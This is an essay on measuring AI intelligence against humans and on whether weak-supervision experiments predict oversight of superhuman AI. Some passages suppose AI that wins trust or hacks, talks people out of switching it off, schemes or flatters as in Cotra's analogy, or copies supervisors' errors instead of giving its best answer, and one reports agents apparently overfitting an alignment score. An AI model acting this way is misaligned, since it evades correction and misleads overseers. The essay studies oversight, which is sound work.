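The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a complete description of chess is one word long. Legg and Hutter measure this length, K, on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats choosing this machine as equivalent to choosing a programming language.

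For many purposes, the choice of machine hardly matters. Any such machine can simulate any other by running an interpreter, a program that translates between them. If the interpreter is 500 bits long, switching machines adds at most 500 bits to any description, which is negligible for a description of a million bits. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that theorists therefore usually treat the choice as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold on every machine.

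The Legg–Hutter measure, however, gives most of the weight to the shortest descriptions, where a fixed number of bits can make an enormous difference. A 20-bit interpreter can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of reference machine can give an agent that does nothing a nearly perfect score. An environment can base all its rewards on the agent's first move. If the agent does nothing, it gets the maximum reward forever, and if it does anything else, it gets zero forever. This environment is computable, so there is a reference machine that gives it 99.9 per cent of all the weight. On that machine, every agent that starts by doing nothing scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001.

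Leike and Hutter used a more elaborate version of this trick to prove that any policy a computer can follow gets very close to the top score on some machine. They also proved that an AIXI designed for one machine can score close to zero on another. They concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence, which Hutter helped invent, is "entirely subjective".

Legg and Hutter had already admitted in 2007 that rankings can change with the reference machine. They proposed using a simple machine, and expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly capable agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried by letting machines imitate one another at random, with short interpreters more likely than long ones, to see where the process would settle, but it never does.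 Another idea is to allow only machines with a short interpreter on some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard.

Researchers can list properties that a good machine should have, but neither of the following two narrows the choice to one machine. *Universal Agent Mixtures* suggests symmetry, and Leike and Hutter mention a symmetric weighting under which an agent that acts at random scores exactly one half. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) argues that if some class of machines is especially suitable for learning from evidence, it can't be one that allows arbitrary weights.

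People could also agree on a reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests something similar for a related theory of prediction. If everyone settles on the same "Schelling point" machine (one that stands out enough for people to converge on it), and the programs the theory needs are all short on that machine, the exact choice matters little. Agreement works well for units of length because switching from metres to feet never changes which of two people is taller. But switching reference machines can reverse the order of two minds, so agreement would give us a shared ranking but no assurance that it was right.

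Still, Leike and Hutter's result is about the worst case. It doesn't show that two sensible machines would rank a mouse and a person differently. Rankings are most likely to differ for minds with different strengths, and those are the minds people most want to compare. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice.

### Changing the weights

A small example makes the disagreement easier to see. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a weight and a score between 0 and 1. Here are invented scores for a person and two machines on three tasks:

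| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Machine A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Machine B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The person beats machine A under the first weighting and loses under the second. The person is ahead whenever task 1 has more than 37.5 per cent of the weight, and the scores don't determine whether it should have that much. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe this situation.

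Machine B, by contrast, leads however we weight the tasks. The person never scores more than 0.9 on any task, so no weighted average of the person's scores can reach 0.95. To rank the two, we only need to know who does better on each task, not whether a step from 0.5 to 0.6 means the same on every task. In Stevens's terms, an ordinal scale for each task is enough.

So even if Kelly is right that minds don't fall on a line, a superhuman AI would still be possible. It would only have to dominate us, and dominance requires no common scale. "Smarter than humans" would have a clear meaning for an AI that dominated us, though not for machine A.

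Dominance requires a list of tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. If two agents would act differently in some situation, we can construct an environment that leads both of them into it, then rewards the first forever and the second never. For example, a strong chess program does worse than a beginner in an environment that rewards only bad moves.

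Part of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection still applies here, because someone must decide which tasks go on the list. But the problem is much smaller, since nobody has to decide how much each task counts. The tasks that matter to people are a reasonable place to start for comparing AI with us, even if they would be an unfair test of a dolphin.

### Would an AI be better at everything?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI is more likely to keep some weaknesses than to outperform us at virtually everything. As long as its architecture differs from ours, they expect people to remain better at some things, such as making sense of everyday scenes and using their hands.

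Dominance is a demanding standard because a single exception rules it out. Suppose a system has a 99 per cent chance of beating people at any given task, and the tasks are independent. It would have a 37 per cent chance of winning at all of 100 tasks, and about 1 chance in 23,000 of winning at all of 1,000. Real tasks aren't independent, since an improvement in one often helps with others, and that raises the chance of winning at all of them. Beating the average person at every task is also much easier than beating the best person at each one.

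However, a few exceptions don't reopen the disagreement about weights. If a machine scored 0.89, 0.99 and 0.99 on the three tasks, the person would be slightly better at task 1, so the machine wouldn't dominate. But with equal weights on the other two tasks, the person would come out ahead overall only if task 1 had about 98 per cent of the weight, which hardly anyone would defend. This is presumably why definitions of superintelligence refer to "virtually all" tasks.

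The argument from architecture is also weaker than it looks. A different mechanism gives us reason to expect different mistakes, but, as pocket calculators show, it doesn't give us reason to expect that a machine will always make more mistakes than we do on some task. Kelly's claim that no single entity will beat us at everything depends on what counts as a single entity. He accepts that machines as a class can outdo a person physically. A system that could route each problem to the right specialist program would have the abilities of the whole class, and Genewein and colleagues explicitly allow a superintelligence to consist of millions of instances. Such a system would still fail at any task for which no good specialist existed.

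### Danger without dominance

An AI system doesn't need to be better than people at everything to harm them. One that was far better than humans at breaking into computers and winning people's trust could do a great deal of damage even if it couldn't fold a shirt. The danger depends on how good the system is at those tasks, how well people can defend themselves, and what the system is trying to achieve. A single intelligence score, if we had one, would leave out most of this.

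Chilson and Schwitzgebel note in passing that their view matters for safety, because people with too narrow an idea of intelligence might not recognize a highly capable system that thinks in unfamiliar ways. If such a system made a ridiculous mistake, people could wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

The remaining weaknesses would matter too, because people could exploit them. A system that can't repair its own hardware, for example, depends on someone who can. That person could refuse to help or switch it off, but a persuasive enough system might talk them out of it, or pay someone else to do the repairs.

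## What do tests show about the abilities of AI systems beside those of people?

People can exploit an AI system's weaknesses only if they know what those are, and they usually find out by testing it. Developers rely mainly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. Thousands of language models have scores on some of the same benchmarks, so researchers can look for a general factor in models, as Spearman did in people. They can also compare a model's capability profile with people's, and check whether the same questions are hard for both. Models could resemble people in one of these ways but not in the others.

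### Models that do well at everything

The first analyses disagreed. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) covered 29 models and 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and next-word prediction. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took 3,862 models from a public website, removed near-duplicates until 591 were left, and compared their scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. In people, the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance.

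Later studies mostly found a single factor too. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found one in tests of Danish. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one across several popular benchmarks, though scores on tests with similar content were more closely correlated than the factor could explain. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one in 156 models, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a stronger one in a much smaller group.

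| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance on the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66 per cent |
| *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* | not compared here | 8, in Danish | 75 per cent |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75 per cent |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90 per cent |

These studies used different statistical methods, so small differences between the percentages mean little. But all four are well above the usual human figure.

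Part of the reason is that models are easier to measure. A model doesn't get tired, so it can answer hundreds of questions per test, and luck then has little effect on its score. Ilić and Gignac put the typical reliability of their tests at 0.97, and that of human subtests at perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Dividing each correlation by the reliability corrects for this difference. If human reliability is 0.8, a human correlation of 0.48 becomes 0.60 and the models' 0.73 becomes 0.75, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

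The tests were also very similar. Scores on European history and American history correlated at 0.97, and no test involved spatial ability. Tests this similar would also produce a strong general factor if given to people. Ilić and Gignac point out, though, that even the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

So one language model can be better than another in a fairly general way, and on these tests models differ from one another mostly in degree. But none of the studies included people, so they can't show whether a person would fit anywhere on the models' factor.

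### Size, date and shared text

If a psychologist gave the same tests to children aged 6 to 16 and ignored their ages, the older children would do better at almost everything, and a strong general factor would appear that mostly reflected age. This is why psychologists compare children of the same age. Analyses of AI models, however, usually pool systems that are years apart and were built with vastly different amounts of computing power and data.

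Krakauer checked how much of the factor came from release dates. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though only 19 models had scores on all five of the benchmarks he relied on most. Release date alone accounted for 47 per cent of the variance on a test of school arithmetic problems and 72 per cent on a test of graduate-level science. If the two tests had nothing else in common, they would still correlate at

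√0.47 × √0.72 = 0.58

This is the formula for two tests that share one factor, with release date in place of g. Release date would produce a higher correlation than the average between human tests, even though it isn't an ability.

When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. The remaining 77 per cent could still reflect resources, because some developers spend far more than others in the same month. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A model that has learned more from that text would do better on many tests, even if it used a separate trick for each.

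Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked instead at a model's size, meaning its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The average correlation between scores on 19 language and reasoning tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he allowed for size. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks shared. He thinks this factor is largely a stand-in for size.

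His own method, which lets size influence several abilities, replaced the dominant factor with two of similar strength. But the improvement doesn't seem to come from taking size into account. Kearns got nearly the same two factors without it, as soon as he converted the percentages to a different scale. His conversion allows for lucky guesses and for the fact that scores can't go above 100 per cent. Leaving out two constants, it is

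converted score = ln[(s − c) / (1 − s)]

where s is the share of correct answers and c is the share that guessing would get right. On a test with four options per question, c is 0.25. Going from 50 to 60 per cent then counts as 0.56 units, but going from 89 to 99 per cent counts as 2.54. Whether models have one dominant ability or two therefore depends partly on whether ten percentage points always represent the same amount of progress. As with IQ, nothing in the scores themselves settles that.

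Size is also an imperfect measure of resources, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in how much text they learned from and how much computing power their developers used. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, size accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in general ability.

A general factor need not have a single cause even in people. In models, several known outside causes would produce one, but nobody has shown that any of them works like whatever produces g in humans. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses the same statistics but describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical, not cognitive. Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether the models had intelligence or only achievement, as a student might do well by having studied more.

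### Is the factor breaking up?

Krakauer thinks the general factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024 and then weakened as developers built models that reason at length before answering. He divided the models by period and compared their scores on four tests:

| Models released | Number of models | Variance on the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92 per cent |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80 per cent |
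| From September 2024 | 4 | 64 per cent |

If he is right, AI systems are becoming specialists, and a single measure of their ability will become less useful. But the last row is very weak evidence. Four models can differ from their own average in at most three independent ways, so the first factor had to account for at least a third of the variance whatever their scores were. Krakauer says he can't confirm the change statistically. When he added models one at a time, the first factor's share fell only slightly, from a peak of 95.5 per cent to 93.3 per cent at the end.

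He also removed the general factor from the five-test results and examined the correlations that were left. Seven of the ten were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he took this to mean that the general factor hides specialised abilities that pull against each other. But his general factor was almost a plain average of the five tests. A model's five deviations from its own average have to add up to zero, so if it is above average on some tests it must be below average on others. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of

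−1 / (5 − 1) = −0.25

So we should expect about −0.24 even if no ability pulls against any other.

Even with the general factor removed, scores in competition mathematics correlated with scores in graduate science (0.59), and scores in school arithmetic with scores in writing short programs (0.53). This suggests that models have at least slightly different strengths, with some better at long reasoning and others at routine execution.

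### One number for many benchmarks

A strong common factor makes it reasonable to summarise a model's abilities with a single number, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does with its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index has to compare models from different years, which have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks. Developers stop using a benchmark once every new model gets nearly full marks, and early models would score close to zero on the hard ones that replace it.

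The solution resembles chess ratings. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a, which says how sharply scores rise as models improve. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both, just as ratings can compare two chess players who have never played each other.

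Epoch AI's pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) give OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) an index of about 126, GPT-5 (2025) an index of 150, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) an index of 167. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, GPT-4 should score about 8 per cent, GPT-5 50 per cent and Astra 85 per cent.

The index is an interval scale if the formula is right, but it assumes that each model has a single level of ability. If a model were very good at mathematics and very bad with pictures, the index would place it in between, and it would score higher than predicted on mathematics and lower on pictures. People would be hard to place on the index for the same reason. The average adult would do badly on graduate science and very well on some visual puzzles that models failed for years, so their place on the index would depend mainly on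 which benchmarks it included.

### Eighteen scales and the whole of humanity

Researchers can instead measure abilities separately. ADeLe, a method that Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, uses 18 scales to describe what a question demands. They include logical reasoning, understanding of text, modelling other people's minds, judging what one does and doesn't know, and five kinds of knowledge. A language model follows written instructions to rate each question from 0 to 5 or above on every scale. Researchers can then find the level on each scale at which a given AI system starts to fail.

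This gives a capability profile, but the levels need a common unit. Level 3 in knowledge and level 3 in attention might be equally common among people or not at all. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to supply the unit by tying each level to the share of the world's population that would succeed:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of people who succeed and B is the base of the scale. About 1 person in B^L can answer a question at level L. With a base of 10, that is 1 person in 10 at level 1, 1 in 1,000 at level 3 and 1 in 100,000 at level 5. Of the world's 8 billion people, about 8 million could answer a typical level 3 question and about 80,000 a level 5 question.

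One of the test questions comes from PISA, an international test for 15-year-olds. The question gives a formula that links the length of a man's steps to how many he takes per minute, and asks for his walking speed. Only 19 per cent of the pupils got it right. If 10 per cent of all people could answer it, the question would be at level 1.

ADeLe originally assumed a base of 10 for every scale. Romero and colleagues estimated the bases from test results and got very different values. The last column below follows from their estimates and the formula.

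| Scale | Estimated base | People who succeed at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how much work the task takes) | 32 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 4,900 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 1 in 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 130 |
| Comprehension and expression | about 1 | nearly everyone |

An AI system at level 3 on all five scales would have a very uneven profile when compared with people, even though its levels are equal. The comparison can also reverse the order of a system's strengths. A system at level 4 in knowledge and level 3 in attention seems stronger in knowledge, but about 1 person in 680 could match its knowledge and only 1 in 4,900 could match its attention.

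Romero and colleagues report that, on comparable scales, current models' lead over people is largest in knowledge. We would expect this of systems that have read far more than anyone could in a lifetime. It also adds to the evidence that AI systems are better than people at some things and worse at others.

The weakness is in how they estimated p. Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so they asked language models to estimate the share of people worldwide who would answer each one correctly. They gave a model the question, the share of test-takers who got it right and a description of those test-takers, and asked it to allow for age, schooling, health and forgetting.

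To check this, the researchers had the models use one subgroup's test results, such as those of the younger participants, to predict the results of everyone who took the test. On one set of reasoning questions, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup gave an error of about 7 points, so the models helped. On an international school test of mathematics and science, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points and had a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results. The subgroups' own results had a correlation of about 0.83, so here using the language models was apparently worse than leaving the subgroups' results unadjusted.

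The check was also easier than making estimates for the world's population, because it covered only people who took that test. Small errors matter most at the high levels. If 0.1 per cent of people can answer a question, it is at level 3, but an estimate that is 3 percentage points too high puts it at level 1.5. The top of these scales, where anyone looking for superhuman abilities would most need precision, is therefore about as uncertain as an IQ far above 150.

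"Human level" on these scales is also a lower standard than it sounds. Romero and colleagues note that the whole population includes babies and people with age-related decline, so it may be easier for an AI system to match than a sample of healthy, educated adults. But one can also place specific groups on the scales, so an AI system could be compared with nurses or physics students instead of everyone.

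### Gaps that close, and one that stayed open

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) contrasts the jagged abilities of AI with human understanding, which he thinks usually grows smoothly from beginner to expert. He notes that models can solve research-level mathematics problems but have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. These examples are not measurements, and people's scores on Wechsler intelligence tests are often uneven too. We also can't learn much from a single mistake by a system that its developers may replace within months.

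*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), compares AI systems with a well-educated adult in ten areas, each worth 10 points. The areas are based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities below a general factor. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5 scored 57.

The gains were very uneven. Between the two models, the score for mathematics rose from 4 to 10 and the score for solving unfamiliar problems rose from 0 to 7, but the score for storing new long-term memories stayed at 0. A model can appear to remember a user because software saves notes and feeds them back to the model, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a workaround for the missing ability. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues judged that models still struggle to learn continuously from experience, which suggests that this gap has lasted longer than most.

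It is also the best candidate in these tests for a missing ability in Adler's sense. But it results from how developers currently build and run these systems, and they could change that.

The total also depends on weighting every area equally. A system could score 90 out of 100 while completely lacking one ability, and some jobs would depend on that ability.

The gap between people and AI has narrowed quickly on a newer test, ARC-AGI-3. It is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was 0.5 per cent when the test was released in March 2026. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 per cent.

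The September result depends on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard harness, which the foundation treats as the like-for-like figure. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on a harness with features that OpenAI had designed to manage which information stays available to the model. Much of the remaining gap therefore came from how the system handled its record of the game, and different software could close it without any change to the model.

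In March, someone could reasonably have said that AI lacked an ability that people have. Six months later, the difference looked like one of degree. Other gaps may not close as quickly. The makers of tests like ARC-AGI-3 look for tasks that are easy for people and nearly impossible for current models, so a huge gap at the start is partly a result of how they choose tasks. Developers then work on those tasks. Rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that known weaknesses don't last, but weaker evidence about weaknesses that nobody has yet turned into a test.

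### Are the same things hard for both?

Two minds can get the same score on a test while making quite different mistakes. If they use similar mechanisms, we should expect them to struggle with many of the same questions.

To some extent, tasks that are harder for people are also harder for AI models. Romero and colleagues cite experiments with simple tasks, such as addition and anagrams, in which models' success fell along a smooth curve as the tasks got harder by human standards. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found that models are less likely to succeed at tasks that take skilled people longer. This pattern is useful for forecasting. But as with Raven's puzzles, it isn't strong evidence that models and people share a mechanism, because longer tasks are likely to be harder by any method.

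Haznitrama and colleagues made a more detailed comparison by giving three psychological tests to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The first used puzzles like Raven's. In the second, players had to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes that couldn't contain one. The third was a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. Each test came in picture and text versions. Eleven people also played the box and card games, and nine did the text puzzles.

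Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people have difficulty remembering the state of the box game, whereas models have difficulty using information they already have. People who had to remember their moves scored 0.96 out of 1 on the easy picture version and 0.88 on the hard one. With a record of their moves, people were nearly perfect. The models always had such a record, but several still scored close to zero on the hard picture version.

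That may be too general, because much of the trouble seems to come from reading the pictures. In one version, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. On text versions, the best models matched or beat people on all three tests. But perception can't explain all of the trouble, because the stronger models rarely misread the boxes and more often lost track of which ones they had already ruled out.

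People solved 81 per cent of the picture puzzles but about 44 per cent of those made of letters and symbols, while models did better with text. The people came from different studies and the two sets of puzzles weren't identical, so the exact size of the difference doesn't mean much. The answer format also affected models more than people. People did about equally well whether they chose from eight options or wrote their own answer. When models had to write the answer, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56 to 39 per cent, while GPT-5 rose from 54 to 61.

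Haznitrama and colleagues then compared the overall pattern of what was easy and hard for people and for AI models. Two people's patterns typically correlated at 0.79. The correlation with the human pattern was 0.79 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.72 for GPT-5, so roughly the same things were hard for these two models as for people. For the other eight models, it was near zero or negative.

For most of the models, the errors support a difference in mechanism, which a single score or a common factor could not have shown. The two exceptions were among the most capable models in the study. Perhaps once models can read pictures reliably, they find the same things hard as people do, because only the difficulty of the task itself remains. With ten models and 11 people, this pattern could also be a coincidence.

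Even an identical pattern wouldn't prove that a model thinks as we do. In the card game, the weaker models often found the right rule and then drifted away from it, or went back to one that had already failed. Psychologists have long counted the second mistake in human patients, but it can have quite different causes in a language model. Some models were also much less consistent than people. Gemini 2.5 Pro played the easy picture version of the box game three times under identical conditions, and its scores varied so much (average 0.41, standard deviation 0.38) that its best game was a poor guide to the others.

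## Do experiments with weaker supervisors predict how people would fare with a superhuman AI?

Researchers can check an AI system's answers to puzzles or exam questions against an answer key. If a superhuman AI did work that no person could do, there would be no key, and people would have to judge the work another way. Ajeya Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* illustrates this difficulty with a story about a child. Other researchers have tried to measure it by having weaker people or models supervise stronger ones.

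### A child hires a chief executive

In Cotra's story, an eight-year-old inherits a company worth a trillion dollars and has to hire an adult to run it. The child has no trusted adult to ask and sees no CVs or references, so the child has to choose based on an interview or work trial that he or she designs. Some applicants, the "Saints", really want to help. "Sycophants" do whatever pleases the child in the short term, and "Schemers" want the company's wealth and power for themselves.

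The child could ask the candidates to explain their plans, but can't tell a good plan from one that only sounds good. The child could hire the adult whose decisions most resemble the child's own, but a company run on an eight-year-old's decisions would soon fail. Or the child could let several adults run the company for a while and choose whoever got the best results, but a Sycophant might get results that delight an eight-year-old and ruin the company later.

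Cotra compares the child to people who train a powerful AI model. Training finds a model that performs well, and people judge its performance mainly by what it does, since they understand little of what happens inside it. Her story illustrates how a judge who knows less than the candidate can reward the wrong thing, even if the candidate means no harm.

The story also makes several assumptions, and Cotra says it isn't a perfect analogy. The candidates already have motives and long-term plans, but optimists expect AI models to be more like tools. The child has no helpers, whereas people might get some AI systems to check others. The adults are better than the child at everything the job requires, so the story leaves out AI systems that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The child will also grow up to understand the company, but we can't assume that people will ever understand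 a superhuman AI. So the story shows how supervision could fail, but not how likely that is.

### Between novices and experts

Cotra also proposed an experiment called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and then the experts check the outcome. For example, people with no medical training could try to make a model give sound medical advice, and doctors would then assess the advice.

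Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version with two sets of multiple-choice questions, using answer keys in place of the experts. Participants could question a language model in a chat window. One set, MMLU, came largely from practice papers for school, university and professional exams. The other, QuALITY, was about short stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

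| Percentage correct | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, answers combined | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone, and they closed 55 per cent of the gap to the experts on the exams and 63 per cent on the stories. On the stories, they learned to ask the model for a quotation and then look for it in the text. On the exams, they asked about each possible answer in a new conversation, to see whether the model contradicted itself.

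The experiment was small, with four people on each task after Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth who did far better alone than the others and beat the model. The exclusion makes sense, because someone who knows more than the model isn't a weak supervisor, but it makes it harder to notice cases where the model's help is useless. The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which of their habits worked. People supervising a superhuman AI would often not get that feedback.

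The participants were also overconfident. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, their combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99 per cent, yet about 19 per cent of those answers were wrong. Like Cotra's child, some participants knew too little to check claims that sounded plausible, and they accepted some that were false.

The story questions are a less worrying case, because the participants lacked only time and any of them could have understood the story in half an hour. Their success shows that people can check a faster reader, but not that they can check a mind whose ideas they couldn't follow.

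### Students that outgrow their teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI replaced the human supervisors with small language models, which made the experiment quick to repeat. They first trained a small model on correct answers to a task. The small model then answered new questions, making some mistakes, and the researchers trained a much larger model on those answers. They also trained the larger model separately on correct answers to estimate the best it could do.

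The larger model might learn to copy its supervisor's mistakes. But it has already learned a lot from its original training text, so the supervisor may only need to show it which task to do. A pupil who spells well can tell that a teacher wants correct spelling, even if the teacher's word list has a few errors. Burns and colleagues call it weak-to-strong generalisation when the larger model performs better than its supervisor.

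They measure success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here the ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it has reached the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 78 per cent and the ceiling is 90 per cent, the student has gained 18 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.6. A student with a respectable PGR can still make many mistakes. This one gets 22 answers in 100 wrong, compared with 10 at its ceiling.

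The results varied greatly between tasks. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40 per cent when the supervisor was only a little weaker, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. Results were worst for predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the task closest to how developers train chatbots to behave well. Students usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap on that task.

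Students did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. When a student was much more capable than its supervisor, it often improved early in training and then got worse as it fitted the supervisor's answers more closely. Stopping training when the student was at its best would have helped, but the researchers could find that point only by looking at the correct answers, which they called cheating.

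One remedy was to reward the student for being confident in its answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. But the reward only helps if the student's answers are usually good, and people couldn't easily check whether a superhuman AI's answers were.

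### Where the authors expect the comparison to fail

Burns and colleagues list two main ways in which their set-up differs from people supervising a superhuman AI, and both could make their results too optimistic. One is that a superhuman AI trained on human text would probably be very good at predicting what people think, so it might learn to give the answer a person would give, mistakes included, instead of its own best answer. The student models in their experiments had no such training in imitating small models, and larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did.

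The other difference is that the students' training data probably included examples of people doing similar tasks well. Simple science questions, for example, are all over the internet. Superhuman knowledge wouldn't appear in any human text, so it might be harder for a weak supervisor to draw out. The researchers tested this a little by having an old image classifier, AlexNet, supervise newer models that had learned from pictures without labels. The newer models still did much better than AlexNet, which is encouraging, but people are good at recognising objects and could check every answer.

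They add that nobody knows how developers will build superhuman models, which may learn in qualitatively different ways from today's. They also suggest checking the approach by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest current models, an experiment that would be quite close to Cotra's story.

### Better teachers, or better filters?

Later work has mostly examined how good the weak supervisor needs to be. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses mathematical bounds to argue that the main limits come from the supervisor and what the training rewards. The supervisor has to do well on new questions and be well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. The people in the sandwiching experiment weren't well calibrated on the exam questions, so they wouldn't have met the second requirement.

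A supervisor can be useful without knowing the right answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses labels that only rule out a wrong answer. For example, a heart specialist might not know which disease a medical abstract is about, but could say that it isn't heart disease. Automated searches guided by such labels found ways of organising AI systems that worked better on graduate-level science, mathematics and medical abstracts than hand-designed ones did.

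Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, throw away the supervisor's doubtful answers. They train a small network to estimate from the supervisor's internal activity whether each answer is right, and then train the student only on the highest-rated answers. In one case the supervisor averaged about 53 per cent on tests of general knowledge, but around 98 per cent of the answers they kept were correct. The students then did about as well as if they had learned from correct answers.

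That is impressive, but the method works partly by making the supervision much less weak. Training the filter also requires some questions with known answers. These can come from a different set, but the filter works less well if the type of task changes, say from multiple choice to chess. And no one could read a human supervisor's internal activity in the same way.

The headline figures also use a different measure. Uzunoğlu and colleagues count progress from the untrained student's score, whereas Burns and colleagues count it from the supervisor's. One experiment had a supervisor at 43.1 per cent, an untrained student at 73.8 and a ceiling of 81.2:

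| Student's training | Score | Recovery from untrained student | PGR from supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 0 per cent | 81 per cent |
| Supervisor's answers, unfiltered | 74.7 | 12 per cent | 83 per cent |
| Supervisor's answers, filtered | 80.9 | 96 per cent | 99 per cent |

The student had a PGR of 81 per cent before the supervisor taught it anything. A high PGR may therefore depend more on what the student already knew than on the supervision.

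Import AI (April 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, described an attempt to automate this research. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days on the best existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 with a pair of small models. Copies of Claude then worked on the problem for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97.

The agents could send their methods to a server for scoring, but people would have no such server with a superhuman AI. Anthropic concludes that the main difficulty is now to find measures that agents can improve on without overfitting, that is, without finding methods that work on the test but not elsewhere. That may have happened here, since The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement vanished in production. A near-perfect score on one pair of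 small models is therefore weak evidence even about today's larger models.

### Two debaters and a judge

Debate is meant to give a weak supervisor more help. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a human judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than making it convincing, so the judge can rely on each debater to point out the other's mistakes.

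Early results were discouraging. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave judges arguments for a right and a wrong answer, followed by counter-arguments, but the judges did about as well without the arguments or counter-arguments.

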